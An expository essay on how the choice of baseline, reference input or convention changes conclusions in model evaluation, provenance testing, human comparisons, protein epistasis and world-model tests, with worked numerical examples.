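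The mix of prompts can reverse a comparison. Suppose model A adds caveats to 80 percent of its medical answers and 10 percent of its coding answers, while model B adds them to 50 percent and 30 percent. If half the prompts are medical and half are about coding, A adds caveats to 45 percent of its answers overall and B to 40 percent. If a tenth are medical and the rest are about coding, A adds them to 17 percent and B to 32 percent. A hospital and a software company could therefore disagree about which model is more cautious and both be right, because they send different mixes of prompts.

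In *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026) studied how the prompts limit which models a tester can tell apart. They fine-tuned 100 copies of a small Qwen model on questions and answers from Yahoo Answers, including questions about politics for only half of them. They then trained a classifier on the answers of some of these models and used it to identify which of the others had been trained on politics. The classifier made the fewest errors when the prompts were about politics and the most when they were about topics that none of the models had been trained on.

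In their theory, the squared distance between two models' answers to a prompt q is a sum over the respects in which models can differ:

distance² = Σ αₖ(q) · φₖ(model 1, model 2)

Here φₖ is how much the two models differ in respect k, such as exposure to politics, and αₖ(q) is how strongly the prompt q brings out that difference. If αₖ(q) is zero, the prompt cannot reveal the difference, however large it is.

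In the simplest case, only one difference between the models matters. If a share ρ of the prompts don't reveal it (α = 0), the chance that m randomly chosen prompts all miss it is ρᵐ. When ρ is 70 percent, 9 prompts bring this chance below 5 percent, but when ρ is 99 percent, it takes 299. The full bound also has a term for the number of models with known labels. If there are too few to learn from, more prompts don't help.

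Testers usually don't know in advance which prompts are informative, but they can estimate this from how much the labeled models' answers differ. Helm and colleagues tried this on three tasks, one of which was to identify chatbots with access to restricted company documents. In that task, the error was close to zero after 10 prompts estimated to be informative, but still above 10 percent after about 20 prompts estimated to be uninformative. Even prompts designed to be irrelevant did better than chance, so prompts with α exactly zero are probably rare. The method needs a collection of similar models whose labels the tester already knows, and the experiments used 80.

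### Testing whether one model derives from another

A provenance test checks whether one model is derived from another, for example by fine-tuning. Developers may use one to enforce a license, or to find every product built on a model later found to be faulty.

A fine-tuned model usually still behaves much like its parent. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) use this similarity to test whether one model derives from another. They send the suspected parent and child short random prompts and count how often both give the same next token. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the researchers also measure how often the child agrees with each of a set of control models. They conclude that the child derives from the suspected parent only if it agrees with that parent significantly more than with every control. In tests on more than 600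 models, 90 to 95 percent of the relationships they reported were real, and they found 80 to 90 percent of the real ones.

The choice of controls can cause both false positives and false negatives. If the suspected parent specializes in code and the controls are general models, an unrelated code model may look like its child. If one of the controls derives from the suspected parent, its outputs can match the child's so often that the test misses a real relationship. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to cases with several possible ancestors. Its method repeatedly selects models that are significantly more similar to the target than expected, and returns a set meant to include every true relative with a chosen level of confidence.

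Similarity can mislead even with reasonable controls, as Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. They measured how often other models agreed with the open model Pythia-1.4B.

| Model | Agreement with Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|
| The most similar of ten unrelated controls | 64.5% |
| A model fine-tuned from Pythia-1.4B | 77.1% |
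| A sibling trained separately on nearly the same data | 79.8% |

With these ten controls, the test would wrongly indicate that one sibling derives from the other (p ≈ 0.00001). No cutoff for agreement could accept the fine-tuned model and reject the sibling. The prompts may have made the problem worse, because they came from the data that both siblings had trained on. Nikolić and colleagues use random prompts and avoid those with predictable continuations.

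Kuditipudi and colleagues propose a test that relies on the order of the training data rather than on similarity. Developers normally shuffle their training data, and language models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. The test checks whether the suspect model gives higher probabilities to texts that came later in the original model's training. A separately trained model should show no such pattern, even if it was trained on the same texts, because the original model's random order didn't affect its training. The tester needs a record of that order, which many developers don't publish.

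The pattern is faint because some texts are much easier to predict than others, whenever the model saw them. A reference model removes much of this variation. For each text x, the tester calculates

log p(x) under the suspect model − log p(x) under the reference model

and correlates the result with the text's position in the training order. A text that is hard to predict is usually hard for both models, so its difficulty mostly cancels. This is the same cancellation that hid the caveats in the two tuned models, but here it removes something the tester doesn't want. The memory of the training order remains, because the reference model never saw that order.

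Using a reference model cut the number of tokens needed about tenfold. For weak correlations, the amount of data needed is proportional to 1/correlation², so a correlation about 3.2 times as strong would reduce it tenfold.

The choice of reference model made a large difference. The table shows the results of testing a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters against its own training order. A good test should give a very small p-value in this case.

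| Reference model | p-value with 20 million tokens | p-value with 4 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Sibling of the same size, trained in a different order | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00003 |
| Pythia with 1 billion parameters | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.06 |
| Pythia with 160 million parameters | 0.001 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters | 0.008 | 0.16 |

With 4 million tokens, a tester who used Llama 3 would have found no significant evidence of a relationship that certainly existed. The sibling works best because it does poorly on the same texts, but this also makes it the model most likely to produce a wrong result in a test based on similarity.

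An unsuitable reference model weakens this test but doesn't produce extra false alarms, as long as the reference has no connection to the training order. A reference that was itself derived from the original model would also carry traces of that order, and subtracting it could cancel the evidence. With suitable references, the researchers obtained p-values of at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. They also found strong evidence that one Pythia model widely used in research was trained on a different version of the data than its documentation states.

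### People as the reference

Claims that a model is "superhuman", or that it lacks an ability people have, compare it with people. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how much such claims can depend on the way researchers test the people. They gave 960 two-choice questions about images to 120 people and 20 models. The people saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either only after the image or both before and after it. The table shows the accuracy of the 100 people who took part online.

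| | Image shown for 80 milliseconds | Image shown for as long as the person liked |
|---|---|---|
| Question only after the image | 66.9% | 75.8% |
| Question before and after the image | 68.7% | 81.0% |

Thirteen of the 20 models beat the people in the top left cell, but only six beat those in the bottom right. Seven models are therefore above or below human level depending on a detail that benchmark reports rarely mention. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports on benchmarks of this kind and found that 52 had no human score and only one gave a time limit for its human participants.

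The researchers recommend comparing models with people who see the question first and take their time, because that is closest to how testers treat models. They don't regard these people's score as the limit of human ability. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, people scored 60.6 percent even under these conditions, while the benchmark's own report gives a human score of 98.95 percent. The cause of the gap is unclear, but the participants couldn't zoom in, and some details may have been too small to see on their screens.

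Asking models to imitate people is no substitute for testing people. Kang and colleagues asked 12 models to predict what a person would answer under each condition, such as after an 80-millisecond glimpse. The models' accuracy changed by at most 3 percentage points across the conditions, while real people's accuracy changed by 14.

Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets is holding are old". Lampinen objected that the people had received detailed instructions, training and feedback, while the models got no examples or explanation. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), which recounts the dispute, argues that the models may have done worse because the task was unclear to them, even if they could handle the grammar. The original comparison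 therefore couldn't show that the models lacked the ability, though they may still have lacked it. A fairer test would give both groups the same instructions and examples.

Researchers sometimes assume how people would do on a test instead of measuring it. Earlier work suggested that models don't really follow their instructions, because they did well even when the instructions were misleading or irrelevant. This assumed that people would do worse. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) tested the assumption by giving people the same instructions for a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The assumption was right for misleading instructions, and people behaved differently from every model except GPT-4. With irrelevant instructions, people behaved like the models and seemed to do the sentence task by default. So doing the task despite irrelevant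 instructions isn't evidence that a model reads instructions less carefully than a person does.

The choice of human participants can also change the conclusion. Suppose a model scores 70 percent on a biology test where first-year students average 50 and specialists average 85. The model is above human level when compared with the students but below it when compared with the specialists. The students are the relevant group for someone worried that the model could help a beginner do something dangerous. A laboratory that wants to replace an expert adviser with the model should compare the model with the specialists.

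*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developers recruited them. It also asks developers to state which resources the participants could use and how their test differed from the model's. If the specialists in the example had worked without reference books while the model could search the web, their score of 85 percent might understate what they can do in a laboratory.

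## Stating findings that do not depend on one baseline

When different baselines give different findings, a tester can repeat the test with a stated list of baselines and report the range of results, which shows how much the finding depends on the choice. Averaging over many baselines, or converting everyone's results to one convention, makes results comparable across researchers. None of these methods removes the dependence on the baseline, so a tester who wants to remove it has to report an invariant, a property that stays the same whichever baseline or equivalent internal description they use.

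### Trying every reference input

The lamp with two switches in series has only four possible reference inputs, so a tester can try them all. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, analyze a system with the same outputs, but with two positions in a protein instead of two switches. They ask how much of the variation in output the main effects explain without the interaction. A tester can measure this by adding up the main effects to predict the output for every setting, then squaring the correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

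| Reference input | Effect of changing A | Effect of changing B | Interaction | Variation explained by main effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0% |
| A on, B off | 0 | +1 | −1 | 33% |
| A off, B on | +1 | 0 | −1 | 33% |
| Both on | −1 | −1 | +1 | 67% |

A tester who tried only one reference input could report that main effects explain none of the variation, or two thirds of it. A better statement, based on the complete set of reference inputs, is that main effects explain between 0 and 67 percent of the variation, depending on the reference input, and the interaction always has a size of 1. Park and colleagues write that the interaction changes in both magnitude and sign, but in their own numbers only the sign changes. This also follows from the rule for changing the reference input.

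Some findings need only one baseline. If changing switch A reliably changes the lamp from even one starting position, then the lamp depends on A, and no further test can undo that finding. Showing that A does nothing, however, requires testing it from every starting position.

Adding baselines can widen a range of results but never narrow it, so a range is hard to interpret without the list of baselines that produced it. Those baselines also have to differ in ways that matter. For an image classifier, baselines made with ten different widths of blur all leave a blue sky blue. The comparison of integrated gradients with its two variants used three quite different starting images as baselines. The original method never came first with any of them, but which variant did better depended on the starting image.

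### Why the list has to come first

When results are noisy, trying many baselines produces false positives. Suppose a hiring model ignores applicants' names, and a tester checks for an effect of the name against 20 baselines, accepting a 5 percent risk of a false positive each time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, as Yang and colleagues did, corrects for this, but readers can check the correction only if they know how many baselines the tester tried. If the tester tries baselines until one shows an effect and reports only that one, the result looks as if it came from a single test.

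Requiring an effect to be significant with every baseline limits false positives without any correction for multiple tests. If there is no real effect with even one baseline, the test with that baseline would have to come out significant by chance, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. But this requirement also makes real effects easy to miss. If each of 20 independent tests has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, all 20 will detect it only about 1 percent of the time. A company that wanted to hide a bias could therefore keep adding baselines until the test with one of them missed it.

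Both kinds of cherry-picking become harder if the tester writes down the baselines, the measure and the rule for combining the results before seeing any outputs. The question being tested should determine the baselines. A tester who wants to know whether Dave's profession affects the model's guess about his interests could use every profession in a published employment table, instead of the first five that come to mind. A tester who thinks of a new baseline later can still try it, report that it was added later and confirm the result on new prompts.

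### A dispute about averaging in genetics

Geneticists have argued at length about whether averaging is better than using one reference. The systems they study are simple enough that the arguments can be checked by hand. A protein is a chain of amino acids. Researchers swap amino acids at several positions, measure how well each variant works, and try to infer how the sequence determines the function. The reference input is usually one protein, called the wild type. Geneticists call interactions between mutations epistasis.

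Park and colleagues argue that many studies exaggerated complex interactions by measuring everything from a single wild type. Each interaction is then calculated by adding and subtracting many individual measurements, so errors build up, as they do for interactions among many words in a prompt. Anything unusual about the wild type also affects the calculated interactions. They propose reference-free analysis, which measures from the average of all variants. The effect of an amino acid is the average output of the variants that contain it, minus the average of all variants.

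Averaging over many variants can base each estimate on a lot of data. In *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor*, Metzger, Park and colleagues (2024) studied four positions with 20 possible amino acids each, which makes 160,000 variants. Each main effect is an average over 8,000 variants, and each pairwise interaction is an average over 400. If the measurement errors were independent, averaging 8,000 measurements would make the typical error about 89 times smaller.

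Park and colleagues reanalyzed 20 published datasets this way. They also allowed for an S-shaped curve between a protein's underlying score and the measured output, because instruments cannot register very low or very high values. Main effects and pairwise interactions explained a median of 96 percent of the variation, and more than 92 percent in every dataset. The researchers concluded that the rules linking sequence to function are simple.

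Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024) replied to a preprint of this work in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*. Their example is again a system with the lamp's outputs, which they describe in two ways. If each input is 0 or 1, the output is

y = z₁z₂

which has no main effects and an interaction of 1. If each input is instead −1 or +1, the output is

y = ¼ + ¼x₁ + ¼x₂ + ¼x₁x₂

which has two main effects and an interaction, all equal. Replacing each x with 2z − 1 turns the second equation into the first, so they describe the same lamp. The first measures from "both off" and the second from the average of all four settings. Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2015), in *The context-dependence of mutations*, had already shown that such conversions work for any number of positions with two options each.

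Dupic and colleagues also point out that most of the original studies calculated interactions using least squares rather than by subtracting individual measurements. Least squares chooses the effects that minimize the total squared error over all variants, and these studies left out interactions above a certain size. With this method, both descriptions make the same prediction for every variant, so they explain the same share of the variation. Dupic and colleagues conclude that the two sides had found the same landscapes but interpreted the numbers differently.

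### The later reply, and who was right

Park and colleagues answered in December 2024 in *On the Analysis of Protein Genetic Architecture*. They accept that the effects can be converted from one description to the other but deny that this makes the analyses equivalent. The lamp shows why. If a researcher leaves out the interaction and fits only main effects by least squares, measured from "both off", the result is

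y = −0.25 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂

With "both off" as the reference, the true starting output is 0 and neither switch does anything alone, but the fitted equation gets all three numbers wrong. Its 0.5 is the average effect of a switch, which lights the lamp only in the half of cases where the other switch is on. The fit also explains 67 percent of the variation whichever input is the reference, although the true figures in the table run from 0 to 67 percent. Least squares therefore estimates average effects even when a researcher writes the result in the notation of a single reference. Park and colleagues are right about this, and it matters to anyone who reads such an equation as a list of what single mutations do to the wild type.

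They are less convincing about large interactions. Dupic and colleagues say that interactions among many mutations can be widespread and significant yet explain little of the variation. Park and colleagues call this contradictory and attribute it to measurement noise and bias in the fitting. But a lamp with five switches in series behaves in exactly this way without any noise. Measured from "all off", it has a single effect, a five-way interaction of 1. Measured from the average, the same lamp is

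y = (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)(1 + x₃)(1 + x₄)(1 + x₅) / 32

Multiplying this out gives 31 effects of equal size, one for each possible group of switches. The five-way interaction is one of them, so it accounts for 1/31 of the variation, or about 3 percent. A large interaction that needs five mutations at once affects few variants, so a measure based on all variants gives it little weight.

Noise could still explain some of the interactions that earlier studies reported. Park and colleagues simulated a protein with five positions, no five-way interactions and a little measurement error, and the standard fit produced large five-way interactions anyway. That fit had as many unknown effects as measurements, so it could not average out errors. For one antibody with 16 positions, Dupic and colleagues used up to 65,536 variants to estimate 6,885 effects, which gave them much more data per effect. They estimated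 that the typical error in its five-way interactions was about 0.005, and some of those interactions reached 0.5.

The 20 datasets do not clearly rule out proteins that work like the five-switch lamp. Main effects and pairwise interactions alone would explain only 15/31 of the lamp's variation, or 48 percent, but adding the S-shaped curve lets a model describe the lamp perfectly with no interactions at all. The model counts the switches that are on and passes the count through a steep curve that rises between 4 and 5.

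What counts as an interaction therefore depends on the scale of the output as well as on the reference input. According to *Distinguishing direct interactions from global epistasis using rank statistics* (2025), geneticists have worried about this since R. A. Fisher introduced the idea, because effects that multiply look like interactions in a model that adds them. Park and colleagues defend their curve by reporting that it improved the fit in 17 of the 20 datasets, especially where many variants were outside the measurable range. Dupic and colleagues simulated a protein with four real interactions and no limit on the measurable range. They found that fitting only main effects left a curved pattern that a researcher could easily mistake for the effect of such a limit.

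The exchange shows that averaging makes results steadier and keeps one odd reference from dominating them, but the results still depend on the population, as they do with independent averaging. Dupic and colleagues note that adding a position to the study, or no longer varying one, can change every averaged effect. For example, wiring a third switch into the lamp in series halves the average effect of switch A, from 0.5 to 0.25. Poelwijk and colleagues, who favor averaging, call the choice of what to average over a key issue.

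Whether to average over many baselines or use one depends on the question. In a species that reshuffles its genes every generation, a mutation turns up alongside many combinations of other mutations, so its average effect matters. When an antibody evolves one mutation at a time from a known starting sequence, the relevant effect is what each mutation does to that sequence. Park and colleagues agree that a single reference is legitimate for questions of this second kind. A tester likewise chooses whether to compare "lawyer" with "doctor" or with an average over many professions.

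### One convention for redundant numbers

Some disagreements arise only because a model has redundant parameters. Suppose a model predicts how strongly a protein binds to DNA by adding a constant to a score for the letter (A, C, G or T) at one position. Adding 2 to the constant and subtracting 2 from all four scores changes no prediction, so the individual scores have no meaning until researchers agree on a convention. Physicists call this redundancy a gauge freedom, and they call choosing a convention "fixing the gauge".

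| Convention | Constant | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Scores add up to zero | 7 | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wild type, here A, scores zero | 9 | 0 | −3 | −2 | −3 |

All three rows predict 9 for A, 6 for C, 7 for G and 6 for T. A researcher using the second row might say that A strengthens binding, while one using the third might say that A does nothing and the other letters weaken it. Both would agree on the invariant, which is that A scores 3 more than C.

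*Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* (Posfai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that the second and third conventions belong to one family. Both set a weighted average of the scores at each position to zero, and they differ only in the weight given to each letter. If all letters have equal weight, the scores at each position add up to zero, and if only the wild type's letter has weight, that letter scores zero. Using a single reference is therefore the same as averaging over a population of one, so the two sides of the genetics dispute were using different conventions from the same family.

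Researchers can compare two studies number by number after converting them to the same convention, but the convention is still not a fact about the protein. Summary scores can also be misleading. For example, the sum of the squared scores is 22 in the first and third rows but 6 in the second. Rizzato, Coucke and colleagues (2019), in *Inference of compressed Potts graphical models*, warn that a common measure of how strongly two positions interact also changes with the convention.

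The choice of convention matters when the fitting method favors small or few coefficients, as many methods do to avoid fitting noise. The equation y = z₁z₂ describes the lamp with one nonzero coefficient, while the average-based equation needs four. With limited data, a method that penalizes nonzero coefficients may therefore find the lamp's equation in one notation and miss it in the other. Dupic and colleagues say that their equivalence no longer holds with such penalties. According to their preprint, Park and colleagues used such a penalty, but they report that it doesn't account for their results.

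### Two systems that no input can tell apart

Systems with memory have a similar redundancy. Consider two systems that each store one number, h, and update it whenever they receive an input, u. They then produce an output, y, from the updated number, h′:

- First system: h′ = 0.5h + u, and y = 2h′
- Second system: h′ = 0.5h + 2u, and y = h′

Both start with h at 0. The table shows what happens after a single input of 1.

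| Step | Input | Stored in the first system | Stored in the second system | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second system always stores twice the number that the first one does. Doubling both sides of the first system's update rule gives 2h′ = 0.5(2h) + 2u, which is the second system's rule with 2h as the stored number. The outputs therefore match for every series of inputs, and the two systems differ only in the units they use for their memory.

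To see what behavior does reveal, let b be the weight on the input and c the weight on the output. If a system of this kind receives an input of 1 and then only zeros, its output t steps later is

y = bc × 0.5ᵗ

From inputs and outputs, a tester can work out the decay (0.5) and the product bc (2), but not b or c separately. The tester can therefore report that the system loses half of its memory at each step as a finding about the system. The tester can't report that the system doubles its input before storing it, because that is true of only one of the two and nobody can tell which from outside.

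The decay also does not depend on the starting point. If the first system starts with h at 10, its outputs are higher, but the input of 1 still adds 2, then 1, then 0.5 to what they would have been without it. This holds because the update rule only adds and multiplies by fixed numbers, so it would not hold for most neural networks.

Even the decay of 0.5 describes only the part of the memory that inputs can change and outputs can reveal. A third system could store a second number that fades by only 10 percent per step and never affects the output. It would behave the same as the other two, so no tester would find the slower memory.

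### States as histories that continuations separate

Many systems don't store a single number, so testers need a definition of internal state that doesn't rely on units. In computer science, two histories (the inputs so far) lead to the same state if every continuation (the inputs that might come next) would produce the same outputs after both. This definition doesn't depend on how the system stores anything, so it identifies the same states for every internal design with the same behavior.

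One example is a system that reads a string of letters and answers "yes" if the number of a's is divisible by 4. It has four states, one for each remainder. The table shows its answer after different continuations.

| Remainder so far | No continuation | After adding "a" | After adding "aa" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | No | No |
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |

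A tester who adds nothing to the strings sees only "yes" or "no" and so finds two states. Adding "a" as a second test separates remainder 3 from the others, which makes three. Adding "aa" as a third test reveals all four. Adding "aaaa" would reveal nothing new because it always gives the same answer as adding nothing, just as a repeated change adds no rank to a design matrix.

A finite set of continuations is a kind of baseline. If it is too small, the tester will merge states that differ. Adding continuations can split a group of histories but never join two groups, so the tester may undercount the states but won't overcount them. A tester who finds two groups can therefore correctly report "at least two states", but not "two states".

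A tester who can assume an upper limit on the number of states knows when to stop trying longer continuations. With no continuation, the histories fall into two groups, as long as the system sometimes says yes and sometimes no. Each time the tester allows one more letter, either at least one group splits or no group will split however long the continuations get. A system with at most n states therefore needs continuations of at most n − 2 letters, which is two letters in this example. The tester also needs histories that reach every state. Nobody knows a useful value of n for a language model.

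### Does a model that gives directions know the map?

To test whether a language model has a world model, an internal account of the situation its text describes, researchers often check whether its next move is legal in a game or on a map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show that a system can score well on this test without a world model. In their version of Connect Four, players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If each column can hold 1,000 disks, a system that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in over 99 percent of positions. The test looks only one move ahead, but most positions differ only in which long sequences of moves are legal.

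The researchers therefore built two tests from the definition of a state. One takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The other takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are valid after one but not the other. A model allows a continuation if it gives each of its steps a probability above 1 percent. These probabilities are the only information the tests use from the model.

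Three models learned from directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, where a state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination. The first was trained on the shortest routes, the second on the routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed to represent traffic, and the third on random routes.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Same state, same continuations | Separating continuations found |
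|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest with varied lengths | 100% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | 100% | 50% | 100% |

All three trained models look perfect on the legal-turn test, but the other tests show that even the best one often treated two routes to the same place as if they led to different places. When the researchers tried to draw the map implied by that model's directions, they needed streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets.

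The failures had practical consequences. The model trained on the shortest routes gave valid directions 99 percent of the time, but only 69 percent when the researchers replaced 1 percent of its turns with random legal ones. The model trained on random routes still succeeded 97 percent of the time when they replaced half of its turns.

Some of the low scores, though, are not evidence of a muddled map. A model trained only on the shortest routes has learned to avoid legal turns that waste time, and the test treats this as not knowing about those turns. The same may be true of the researchers' results for the board game Othello. Good players avoid many legal moves, and a model trained on championship games did poorly on both tests, while one trained on synthetic games did well. The first test is also strict. It counts two histories as different if a turn's probability is just above the threshold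 after one and just below it after the other, such as 1.1 percent and 0.9 percent. The researchers also ran the tests with other thresholds.

They then gave then-current language models puzzles about seating three people, where a state is the set of seatings that fit the statements so far. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of statements left the same seatings open, it allowed the same further statements only 21 percent of the time. A Qwen model had the best score on this test, at 53 percent.

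### Testing against a postulated world

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test what a model learns from further training. The tester postulates a world model, such as the positions of pieces on an Othello board, and gives every state a random label, 0 or 1. The tester then trains the model on a few labeled histories, such as sequences of moves, and checks which labels it predicts for others. If the model relies on these states, it should give the same label to histories that lead to the same board, and often different labels to histories that lead to different boards. The tester repeats this with many random labelings.

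This test is not strictly black-box because it changes the model's weights, but a tester could put the labeled examples in a prompt instead. Like the definition of a state by continuations, the test depends only on which histories share a state. Earlier methods that read a model's internal activity gave different results for Othello depending on whether researchers described the pieces as black and white or as the current player's and the opponent's. The two descriptions contain the same information if you know whose turn it is, and the new test treats them alike.

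After training on records of millions of Othello games, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, made legal moves at least about 90 percent of the time. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for giving the same board the same label, and an untrained copy scored 0.71. Training made the model worse at telling different boards apart, where it scored 0.62 and the untrained copy scored 0.84.

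The researchers found that the likely reason was the model's tendency to give the same label to different boards that allowed the same next moves. When they trained another model to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board with the right set of legal moves. Like the tester who had not yet tried "aa", these models seem to sort histories mainly by continuations one move long, which is all they need to predict the next legal move.

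Vafa, Chang and colleagues also trained a transformer on the orbits of simulated planets. It predicted positions almost perfectly, but when they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. A program that searched for a formula to fit the predicted forces found a different, meaningless one for each of five samples of solar systems. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a comparison system that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

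This is good evidence that the transformer did not readily use Newtonian forces, but it might have had another accurate account of orbits. Before Newton, Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions by fitting ellipses, without using forces. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that small changes to the training could produce either kind of model. They replaced the original study's 7,000 separate position codes per coordinate with continuous coordinates, and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up. Transformers given a long stretch of the orbit then learned to fit ellipses, while those given only the most recent positions learned to represent forces. The first group would fail a test that postulates Newton's account but pass one that postulates Kepler's.

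Defining a state by its continuations cannot distinguish between the two accounts, because both predict the same future positions. For one planet and a star of known mass, the planet's position and velocity determine its elliptical orbit and its place on that orbit. The orbit, the place and the direction of travel in turn determine the position and velocity. Each account can therefore be translated into the other, as h can be into 2h.

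The orbit test could still favor Newton because its labels were not random. In the general version, the researchers used simple sums of the masses, positions and velocities as outputs, and then the force itself. These are easy to learn for a model that stores positions and velocities, and harder for one that stores ellipses. The orbit test therefore depends on how a model encodes its states, unlike the Othello test. Its result holds for the functions the researchers asked the model to learn, so anyone reporting it has to name those functions.
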